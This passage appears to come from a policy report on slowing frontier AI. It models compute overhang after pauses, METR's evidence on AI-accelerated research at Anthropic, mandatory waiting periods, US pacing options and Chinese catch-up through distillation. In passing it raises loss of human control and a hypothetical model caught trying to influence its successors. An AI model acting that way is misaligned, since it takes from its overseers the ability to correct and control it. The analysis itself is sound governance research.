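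If computing power quadruples every year, a one-year pause leaves a developer with four times as much, which is an ordinary year's growth. A five-year pause leaves it with about a thousand times as much, and its first training run at that scale would probably waste much of it. The developer could correct its mistakes in a second run, so skipping the intermediate scales might delay it by months rather than years.

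A pause also interrupts the feedback by which new models bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up work on their successors. AI Impacts therefore concludes that a complete catch-up is even less realistic than the simple picture implies.

One objection is that limits on computing power could create a different kind of overhang. In the discussion below the LessWrong copy of *Cruxes for overhang*, a commenter argues that researchers who expect no more chips will look for different improvements from those who expect twice as many. Researchers who expect no more chips might find fundamentally more efficient techniques, some of which might work even better once chips became plentiful. The essay's author replies that developers already have a strong incentive to look for such techniques, and asks for evidence. There is little evidence on either side. The earlier finding that the biggest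 gains appeared only in large models counts somewhat against the commenter's argument, because researchers under a cap could not easily tell which techniques scale.

A short pause therefore meets the conditions for an overhang fairly easily, but little computing power can accumulate before it ends. A long pause could create a huge overhang if investors kept paying for chips that developers were not allowed to use for their most profitable purpose.

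### One developer that stops and restarts

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, provides a model that shows how much time growing computing power could win back. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. The model has a single developer and covers the period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Capability $F$ is 0 at the start of the period and 1 at the end, and it rises at the rate

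$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $K$ is the developer's total computing power and $x$ is the share it spends on capability research. $\phi(F)$ represents the quality of the developer's current model, and a better model speeds up research. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is ½, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so in a year it quadruples and research capacity, $(xK)^{\varepsilon}$, doubles. At full speed, the developer needs 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The growth rate of computing power, the exponent $\varepsilon$ and the share spent on research are illustrative values, not estimates.

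To find the effect of a pause, divide both sides by $\phi(F)$ and integrate:

$$\int_{0}^{1}\frac{dF}{\phi(F)} = \int (xK)^{\varepsilon}\,dt$$

The left side contains no dates. A fixed amount of research separates the Automated Coder from TED-AI, and the developer has to do all of it, regardless of when. Better models shorten the later stages equally with or without a pause.

If research capacity is 1 at the start, it is $2^{t/12}$ in month $t$. The research a developer does between two dates is proportional to the difference between the values of $2^{t/12}$ on those dates. At full speed, the whole job is therefore proportional to $2^{18/12} - 1$. A 12-month pause that begins in month $z$ removes an amount proportional to

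$$2^{(z+12)/12} - 2^{z/12} = 2^{z/12}$$

The developer must make this up after the pause, so it finishes in month $T$, where

$$2^{T/12} = 2^{18/12} + 2^{z/12}$$

If the pause begins immediately, $z$ is 0 and the right side is 3.83. $T$ is then 23.2 months, 5.2 months later than at full speed. If the pause begins in month 15, the right side is 5.21 and $T$ is 28.6 months, a delay of 10.6 months.

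The difference comes from how much work is left. After a pause at the start, the developer still has all of its research to do, but it has twice the capacity it would have had at each stage, so it finishes in 11.2 months instead of 18. After a pause in month 15, only three months' work remains. The extra chips reduce that to 1.6 months, so the developer recovers only 1.4 of the 12 months it lost.

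For a pause of any length $d$, the last term becomes $2^{z/12}(2^{d/12} - 1)$. The table gives the delay to TED-AI in months.

| Length of the pause | Begins in month 0 | Begins in month 9 | Begins in month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 12 months | 5.2 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| 24 months | 12.5 | 17.7 | 21.8 |
| 36 months | 21.6 | 28.4 | 33.4 |

Every pause in the table delays TED-AI, but by less than the length of the pause. The developer can recover at most 18 months, because the work would have taken 18 months without a pause. As pauses get longer, each extra month adds more delay.

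These results assume that computing power grows on schedule whatever the developer does, and that the developer can use all of it effectively on the first day after the pause. AI Impacts treats both as open questions. The assumed fourfold annual growth may also be too fast. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of computing power grew about 2.2-fold a year, based on spending up to mid-2025. That figure measures dollars, and the number of operations grew faster because chips improve. If computing power grew 2.2-fold a year, a 12-month pause at the start would delay TED-AI by 7.2 months instead of 5.2, and one in month 15 would delay it by 11.1 months instead of 10.6.

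However, Gan assumes that the developer does no capability research during the pause. A developer that only postponed a large training run would recover more time than the table shows.

A pause can also delay earlier milestones by more than it delays TED-AI. After a 12-month pause at the start, the first new milestone arrives the full 12 months late, and the gap narrows only as the developer catches up. Suppose the pause doesn't affect a follower, which reaches every milestone eight months after the leader would have reached it without the pause. The follower passes the leader and stays ahead until about month 17. The leader then overtakes it and reaches TED-AI almost three months before it. Gan's model doesn't include a rival, but Gan limits the delay at every milestone because being overtaken at any level might matter.

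### Repeating the original path with fewer chips

The developer does not have to use its extra computing power to catch up. If it starts $\tau$ months late, it can follow its original path exactly, $\tau$ months behind schedule, and spend a smaller share of its computing power on research. Gan calls this the replay identity. With $x_0$ for the original share, $G$ for the growth rate of computing power and $u$ for the months since the developer started,

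$$x_0 e^{-G\tau} K(\tau + u) = x_0 K(u)$$

The right side is the research compute the developer would have had in month $u$ without a pause. The left side is its research compute at the same stage after starting late, when it owns more chips and uses a smaller share of them. After a year, its computing power has quadrupled, so a quarter of the original share provides the same research compute. Gan's developer originally spends half of its computing power on capability research, so a year later it needs to spend one eighth.

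After a one-year pause at the start, a developer can go back to using half of its computing power for capability research and reach TED-AI 5.2 months late. It can instead use one eighth and reach TED-AI 12 months late, which leaves seven eighths for safety research and customers.

Gan uses this to design a policy called learn-then-replay. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then repeats its original path while using all the spare computing power for safety. Customers get nothing until month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received. The policy is attractive if safety research works well, but Gan stresses that nobody has measured how well it works.

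### Whether catching up quickly is dangerous

An overhang could make AI more dangerous as well as making it arrive sooner after a pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. In this scenario, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and when it ends they produce "explosive advances" that are riskier than steady progress would have been. The world also misses the chance to get used to weaker systems first. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, which no government could control.

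The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the permitted level, all ready to race when it ends. The danger would then come from the number of developers at the frontier as well as their speed.

Gan's model divides the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, into two parts. State hazard is the risk from operating a model of a given capability, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the risk from moving to a more capable model, and it depends on how far capability rises, not on how long that takes. A pause adds months of state hazard at one capability level. But if computing power grows during the pause, the developer then moves through the later levels faster and spends less time with the most dangerous models.

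To separate these effects from the benefits of safety research, Gan first assumes that safety research achieves nothing. The scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. This figure comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan notes that other forecasters give much lower ones. Risks add up as a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$, so 75% corresponds to $H = 1.386$.

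A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits, because its model is still fairly weak. Moving faster afterwards reduces the hazard by 0.201. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody learns anything about safety during the year. The benefit shrinks if the pause starts later, because the developer is then waiting with a more dangerous model, and a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

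If safety research is effective, a pause reduces risk much more. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its compute from capability research to safety research, then repeats its original path. Pausing at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start lowers it further.

Bostrom argues that developers should move quickly towards advanced AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, because he thinks researchers learn most about safety when they can study a system that is nearly ready. Gan tests a version of this idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of what researchers learn from early models does not carry over to the most advanced ones. Under these assumptions, the best starting date for a pause moves to month 9.2, but the chance of catastrophe is only slightly lower,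 at 27% compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Both figures depend on the assumed productivity of safety research.

The finding that fast catch-up is safer depends on the stronger assumption that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that the rate of growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high, because dangerous technologies already exist and faster progress can shorten the time the world spends exposed to them. But it identifies an exception, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Faster growth increases the risk of the transition if the hazard rate is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that it rises more than in proportion to speed, so that each step is more dangerous when taken faster.

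For example, suppose a developer moves at speed $v$ and the hazard per month from taking new steps is proportional to $v^p$. A step of fixed size takes time proportional to $1/v$, so its total risk is proportional to $v^{p-1}$. If $p$ is 1, speed doesn't affect the risk of a step, as Gan assumes. If $p$ is 2, going twice as fast doubles the risk of each step.

In Gan's scenario, a developer that restarts after a 12-month pause at first advances twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without the pause. By the time it reaches TED-AI, it is advancing 1.35 times as fast if it paused at the start, but still 1.84 times as fast if it paused in month 15. About three quarters of the danger in the scenario lies in the upper half of the capability range, which a developer at full speed covers in the last three months. A late pause therefore produces the fastest catch-up in the part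 of the range where speed would do the most harm.

With $p$ equal to 2, the early pause is no longer safer. Suppose the risk at full speed is still 75% and safety research again achieves nothing. Taking the steps faster then adds roughly 0.28 to the cumulative hazard, which is more than the net reduction of 0.17 that the pause would otherwise have produced. The probability of catastrophe rises to about 78% instead of falling to 70%.

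Nobody has measured $p$, but there are reasons to think it is above 1 for AI. When progress is twice as fast, models improve twice as much during a month-long safety test, and governments don't pass laws any faster to keep up. AI Impacts also argues that time is most valuable near the end, when researchers have the most powerful models to study and understand the problem better. felipecalerof makes the same point about short pauses. A six-month pause that ends well before models become dangerous adds time when it is least useful, and the snap-back may then use up some of the more valuable time near the end.

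These arguments apply most strongly to a pause in which nobody uses the time well. If a year's pause did produce the fall from 75% to 15% in Gan's scenario, somewhat riskier steps afterwards would not cancel it.

### Releasing computing power gradually

A government can avoid much of the overhang by ending a restriction slowly. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually instead of expiring after a set time. In one such schedule, based on the replay identity, a developer may use only as much research compute on the day the pause ends as it had when the pause began, and its allowance then grows at the old rate. The developer takes every step at its original speed, so a 12-month pause at the start delays TED-AI by 12 months instead of 5.2. The developer can still use the extra chips to serve customers.

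felipecalerof prefers to slow progress without stopping it, using a cap on each company's research compute that rises over time and a tax on heavy use below the cap. Some of the pressure then escapes during the restriction. Companies can also pay more tax as research becomes more valuable to them, although this means that the tax slows them less each year.

A government could also limit the growth of computing power during the pause. In Gan's model, a developer whose computing power does not grow during a 12-month pause is delayed by the full 12 months. If computing power doubles once during the pause instead of twice, a pause at the start causes a delay of 8.4 months. Rodriguez and Cox describe such a limit in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which countries trade permits for computing power and hold growth to one doubling a year.

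Limiting research compute leaves more hardware in existence than limiting chips, and is harder to enforce. felipecalerof warns that a company could record research as customer service to stay under its cap, though a single giant training run would be harder to disguise. Gan adds that inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

Enforcement also becomes harder the longer a restriction lasts. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. felipecalerof thinks governments would eventually have to either let capabilities rise faster or restrict chipmaking and research as well, at great economic cost.

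A company that pauses alone faces no such inspectors and can choose how fast to restart. If it has a large lead, it has time to repeat its original path and use the spare computing power for safety. If a rival has drawn level during the pause, the company has a strong reason to use every available chip to make up the lost progress.

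## Short delays when AI does much of the research

To catch up after a pause, a company needs researchers as well as chips, and by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A company's best model helps find better methods by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. The company uses those methods to train a better model, which speeds up the next round of research. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that the time between models then shrinks, which leaves less time to check that each model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

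How much a pause delays later milestones depends on how much of the loop it interrupts. Suppose a company does research $r$ times as fast with AI as it would without it. If the company bans AI from research for $d$ days and its human staff carry on alone, it loses

$$d\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right) \text{ days}$$

A six-week ban on using AI for research would delay progress by about 4 days if AI speeds up research by only 10%, and by 38 days if AI makes research ten times as fast. The same restriction can therefore cause a much longer delay if it comes later, when AI contributes more to research.

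### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the strength of the loop comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The material they saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, staff numbers, training compute and spending on AI agents, according to the list quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

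METR's main public evidence is the rise in Anthropic's scores on its own capability index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure of around two. The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026, and an earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7.

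METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

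These figures give a rough value for $r$. If progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be working at 1.2 times its old pace instead of 2, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. A six-week ban on using AI in research would then have delayed Anthropic by about 17 days in the autumn of 2026. With METR's low and high figures for the acceleration, the delay would have been 8 or 22 days. These numbers are slightly too low, because the old pace already included some help from AI. Holding back one new model for six weeks should delay Anthropic much less, because researchers would still have the existing ones.

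Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where users of the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Code output has also risen much faster than capabilities. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. A twofold rise in the pace of progress alongside an eightfold rise in code is what one would expect if experiments, rather than programming, are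 now the main limit.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, the redactions also make it harder for followers to catch up.

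Toby Ord reads the public scores differently because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the public scores. METR itself notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. It also notes that the index covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and nobody knows whether AI has improved as quickly at messier work.

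Anthropic had set itself a threshold for extra precautions, which it would reach when AI compressed two years of progress into one. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that this report "overall understates" what was happening, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has now stated in a stock market filing that it has crossed it.

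### Nine-minute tasks

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at tasks from their own staff. Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. Naam calculates that OpenAI's models reach the same success rate on tasks of 16 minutes, after raising the company's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are much longer, at roughly six hours (41 times the Google figure) and nine hours (33 times the OpenAI figure).

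Much of this gap may come from how people measure the length of a task. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much of research can't be marked that way.

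Naam's figures are compatible with METR's, since Naam's describe the length of task a model can handle and METR's describe how fast a company improves. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people. A researcher who hands over dozens of ten-minute jobs a day can get much more done, even if none of the jobs is impressive. Naam and METR also looked at different companies.

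Naam's claim about growth is a bigger challenge to forecasts of a fast takeoff, the period in which AI research accelerates from the Automated Coder to TED-AI and beyond. The length of real-world tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied. If that continues, each new model will add less to the speed of research than forecasters expect. But four months is a short record, and staff may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, faster growth in training compute.

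The loop is therefore already making a noticeable difference at one company. Estimates of what a pause would achieve in 2027 depend mostly on how quickly the loop will strengthen, which is unclear.

### What the delays add up to

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's two research measures and of the longer waiting period that Amodei wants in law. In December 2026, Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone than TED-AI. The table combines both sets of results. Lifland's figures are medians, and the waiting periods apply throughout takeoff.

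| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | SAR | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | SAR | About 2 months |
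| 60- to 90-day waiting period | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay is three times as long as the 14-day wait but has only about a tenth of its effect on TED-AI, because it postpones a single model once. Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they have, and the delayed training run starts with better methods and more chips than it would have had in November. After that, AI continues to speed up AI research as it would have without the delay. A company would lose 2 to 3 days if its research ran 5–7% slower for six weeks and then returned to normal.

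A waiting period applies again each time a better model appears. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, and a rule bars the company from using it for research for 60 days. In those 60 days, the company does as much research with the previous model as it could have done in 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. It loses another 20 with each new model, and after six models it is four months behind.

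If $w$ is the length of the wait and each model multiplies research speed by $r$, the loss per model is $w(1 - 1/r)$. More frequent models, each a smaller improvement, give a similar total. In the limit of a continuous stream of tiny improvements, a short wait causes a delay of about

$$w \ln R$$

where $R$ is the total increase in research speed between the start of the rule and the milestone.

This is why the same rule delays later milestones more. By the time a company reaches TED-AI, its research has sped up further than at SAR, and the rule has withheld more of that increase. A 14-day wait causes a 14-day delay if research becomes about 2.7 times as fast, and a 28-day delay if it becomes 7.4 times as fast. Lifland's medians for SAR and TED-AI fit those two values. Superintelligence comes even later, which may explain Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

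Making the wait longer brings diminishing returns. Gould and Bostock's 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as the 14-day one, but the delay is only 3.4 times as long. A longer wait slows research, so the company's newest model has had less time to pull ahead of the one its researchers may use, and withholding it costs less. In symbols, let $F$ be capability and $v(F)$ the speed of research with a model of capability $F$. Then

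$$\frac{dF}{dt} = v\big(F(t-w)\big)$$

Suppose that equal steps in capability multiply research speed by equal factors, that research becomes 7.4 times as fast overall, and that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed. The equation gives a delay of about 4 weeks for a 14-day wait and 4.5 months for a 90-day wait. These delays are close to Lifland's figures for TED-AI.

### The model behind the estimates

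The AI Futures Project's full model starts from forecasts of how many chips and human researchers a company will have. At each moment, the capability of the company's best model determines how much coding labour AI supplies and how good its research taste is. Coding labour and the computing power available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The company uses what it learns to improve its methods, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better methods and more training compute then produce a more capable AI. Because the forecasters are unsure of most of the numbers, they run the model many times with different assumptions and report the median result.

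In such a model, a waiting period means that the company does its coding and chooses its experiments with an older AI than its best one. Postponing a pretraining run affects only the last step, for a few weeks.

The results depend most on how much each new model speeds up research. If Naam is right that AI's performance on real work lags far behind its benchmark scores, and by a growing margin, $R$ will be smaller than the forecasters assume and waiting periods will achieve less. Recent errors, however, have been underestimates. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to Zvi, and later said METR's report had changed his view considerably. A shortage of computing power for experiments would also limit how much AI speeds up research. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next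 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

The effect of a required wait also depends on when it begins and which models it covers. Lifland calls it generous to assume that a 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei proposes a wait only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use many smaller improvements immediately.

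annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, shows what a working rule might look like. A developer would save versions of a model during training and file a short digital fingerprint of each with an auditor. It could use a version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Training could continue throughout. annawang considered blocking that as well, but expected developers to respond by submitting fewer versions for testing, and better methods to pile up unused until training resumed.

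Under this design, the actual delay would probably be shorter than the modelled one, for two reasons. Developers can prepare experiments during the wait and run them as soon as the new model becomes available. If safety testing is exempt, some of it may also reveal ways to make models more capable.

Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay from postponing the training run. The estimate also leaves out the effect of moving staff to safety and security work.

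### Whether six weeks is a large concession

Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial compared with Anthropic's lead, and a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by giving up six weeks. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic would lose only days of its research lead. It could lose more commercially, since customers may have to wait longer for the next base model.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's measures far too small. That is hard to dispute if the goal is the extra year or two that Amodei himself asked for in September. The postponed run and a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would together delay TED-AI by about a month. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by roughly four months. Lifland thinks that even a year or two would not be enough, and that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. He sees some value in the 14-day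 rule as practice, because a company that has run one waiting period will find it easier to introduce a longer one.

Anthropic's measures also bind only Anthropic. A law would bind every American developer, and the remaining question is what such a law should restrict.

### Four options for the United States

A week after the employees' letter of July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways for the US government to slow development. They differ in when they slow it and by how much.

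The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave none for training or experiments. Some progress would continue, because people could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might generate training data in advance. Apart from these gains and any catch-up after the ban, the delay would be as long as the ban. The AI Futures Project sees the ban as a stopgap until the government can introduce something more sustainable.

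Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power for uses other than capabilities research, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. They would then have less reason to use the safety share to improve their models, because competitors could read the research, so inspectors would not need to judge whether each project was about safety. The remaining 5% could go to capabilities research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing power on them would.

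Gan's model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the delay. The developer in the model spends half of its computing power on capability research, so limiting that share to 10% is a fivefold cut. If the limit applies from the Automated Coder onwards and total computing power keeps doubling every six months, TED-AI arrives after about 28 months instead of 18. The real delay is probably longer than 10 months, because a tenfold cut in research compute slows progress about threefold in Gan's model but by a median of sixfold in the AI Futures Project's simulations.

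Fixed shares add most of the extra time early in takeoff, but the AI Futures Project would prefer to have it late.

A lag on the models used for research puts more of the delay late in takeoff, where the group wants it. The group suggests letting companies use an AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Early in takeoff this would make little difference, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as useful as a new one, but later the older model would be far behind. The nine-month lag is three times as long as the longest wait in Lifland's estimates, so it should delay TED-AI by more than 5 months, but by less than 15 because longer waits have diminishing returns. The simple equation above gives about 10 months.

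This option appeals to people who doubt that AI will soon transform research. If they are right, giving up the newest model would barely slow companies' progress. The rule also lets the public use a model before companies use it to help build its successor. Inspectors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do with practice.

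Under a cap on risk, independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below a limit, without setting a speed. The AI Futures Project applies such a cap to the 18-month takeoff and 75% risk of catastrophe that Gan borrowed, with the aim of lowering the risk to about 40%. With three companies at the frontier, that allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month.

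The 1% figure is for a takeoff that still lasts 18 months. If the cap stretched takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The delay under a risk cap depends on how companies meet it. A company that finds a safer way to build its next model can go ahead at once, but one that catches its models trying to influence their successors might have to stop until it has a fix.

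Assessors would have to quantify something nobody knows how to measure, under pressure from companies with a great deal to lose. A hostile government could use their judgements to punish a particular company, which is much harder to do with a fixed share of computing power. In July, the AI Futures Project called a system based on such assessments its best guess at the ideal, but warned that it would take more preparation. By December, Lifland was arguing for caps on research compute instead of the assessment-based rules Amodei preferred.

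None of the four options could delay AI for long if the United States acted alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic measures can delay AI by "at most a year or so", because Chinese developers would catch up in about that time if American developers stopped.

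## How long followers take to catch a leader that stops

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would take about a year to reach today's American models if American developers stopped. That is longer than most measurements of how far behind they are. Epoch AI, for example, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls the measured lag the backward-looking gap and the forecast catch-up time the forward-looking gap. People usually quote the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one depends on guesses about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

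### Measured leads

Amodei says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers is usually six months to a year at most. Epoch AI's average for the gap with China is consistent with his estimate, but its measurements have ranged from 4 to 14 months.

By the summer of 2026, the gap between Chinese and US models seemed to be closing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute's figure had been six to ten months. By late November 2026, the gap seemed to be widening again, perhaps to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. At that time, Claude Fable 5.2 scored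 65 on a broad index of benchmarks, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

The gap also depends on the task. The Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, above the 83.8% it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* cites this result and stresses that it is only one measure of cybersecurity skill.

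Most of these measurements date a model from its public release, which probably makes the American lead look too short. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch AI's figure for this reason. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Chinese organisations to match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June that year, so they would be about six months behind its release but ten months behind the date on which Anthropic could first use it in its own research, which is the relevant gap for a pause.

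### Own research and copying

A follower improves partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the flow of methods, data and model outputs from the leader. As tilmanr and Schaeffer argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and an American-derived part, and count smuggled American chips as American-derived. To forecast the effect of a pause, it makes more sense to group chips with the follower's own research, because if American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would soon run out of new things to copy, but the Nvidia chips they rent in Malaysia would work as well as before.

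Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the channel with the most evidence. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques. A developer that trains on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit of that work without repeating the trial and error. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Chinese developers do this with American models on a huge scale. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

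It is less clear how much computing power distillation saves. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) offers a weak guess that a developer can use distillation to match a broad range of capabilities with several times less computing power, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it. Smaller models also learn less from distillation. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into models of different sizes, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

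Followers can also copy methods, and just knowing that something works helps them. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. But they still had to work out the details and run the training. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They would not need to run so many experiments if copying could replace research.

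A partial test of how followers fare with less to copy began in the autumn of 2026, when American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. Both accounts come from anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. If the accounts are right, Z.ai's delay shows that a follower slows down when it loses something to copy, and Moonshot's forecast shows how much its own work depends on rented chips.

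Some Chinese developers doubt that copying can put them ahead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of his reasons was that distillation can keep closing the gap with Claude but makes it hard to get ahead.

### The catch-up formula

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this limit into a model of a leading country and a follower. Suppose the follower's own research raises its capability by $a$ each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share $\delta$ of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops, the gap $G$ changes at the rate

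$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G)$$

When the gap is wide, $\delta G$ is large and the follower moves fast. As the gap closes, $\delta G$ shrinks towards zero and leaves only $a$. If the gap was $G_0$ when the leader stopped, then after $t$ months it is

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}$$

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

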